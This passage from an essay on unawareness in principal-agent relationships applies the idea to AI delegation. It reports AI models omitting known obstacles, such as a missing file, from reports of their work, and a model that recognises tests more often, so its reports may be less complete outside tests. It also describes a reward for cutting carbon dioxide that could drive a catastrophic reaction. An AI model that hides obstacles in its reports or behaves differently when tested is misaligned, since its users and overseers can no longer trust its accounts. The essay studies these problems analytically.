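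Responsible doctors lose less by being cautious. They disregard exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, until further studies and reviews confirm them. Their patients still get a sound treatment, but late. This requires institutions that evaluate the evidence, and a client with an unusual problem may not have them. Alexander also limits the refusal mostly to notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar fields.

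A client can limit this loss further by separating the possibilities an advisor mentions from the conclusions he draws. If he says that exchange rates matter and that she should therefore buy a certain fund, she can look up exchange rates, or ask someone else about them, without accepting that she should buy the fund.

### AI systems as advisors

People who delegate work to AI systems face a similar problem, since a system may know of options or difficulties they have not considered. Some researchers doubt that formal models of unawareness can help. The post *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* suggests that few principal-agent models, in which one party acts on another's behalf, include unawareness because those that do "usually aren't very insightful".

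The post describes an example, slightly misremembered from a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which someone rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide without having thought of a chemical reaction that would do this but indirectly kill everyone. The reward could then encourage the system to cause the reaction. The economist Daniel Garrett, when asked about the example, suggested that economists may neglect such cases because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions.

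Critics replied that a model can be useful even if its conclusions follow directly, as with supply and demand. They also argued that ordinary working relationships involve plenty of unawareness, so a model that captured it well would contribute to economics.

Some models of unawareness give results that are hard to guess. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) finds that whether an employer does better to reveal some possible actions to a worker or keep the worker unaware of them depends on how the worker behaves by default. The carbon dioxide example also concerns someone who suspects nothing, whereas Carroll's employer suspects that there are actions she hasn't thought of. It takes a proof to show that a fixed share of output protects her best.

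The post's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the main uncertainty about AI is whether people will overlook a catastrophic action, and models of unawareness assume the answer. We can use them to work out what a receiver should do for a given *p*, but not to estimate *p*. Carroll's guarantee doesn't depend on *p*, but it fails if the worker can gain a lot by harming the employer.

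Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding from tests that these two AI models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles, such as a missing file (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), when reporting their work. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

Even with an exact omission rate, a user would not know how far to trust a report that mentions no obstacles. Suppose a model meets an obstacle in 10% of its tasks and omits it from the report in a fifth of those cases. Of every 100 reports, 92 mention no obstacle, and two of these omit one, so *p* is about 2%. At the same omission rate, *p* would be about 17% if the model met obstacles in half of its tasks. For a user who considers a missed obstacle nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. That user would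 do better to suspect every such report when half of the tasks have obstacles, but to trust them when only 10% do.

Test results may also understate the problem. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, so its reports may be less complete in ordinary use than in tests. Testers also can't count an omission unless they know what the model left out.
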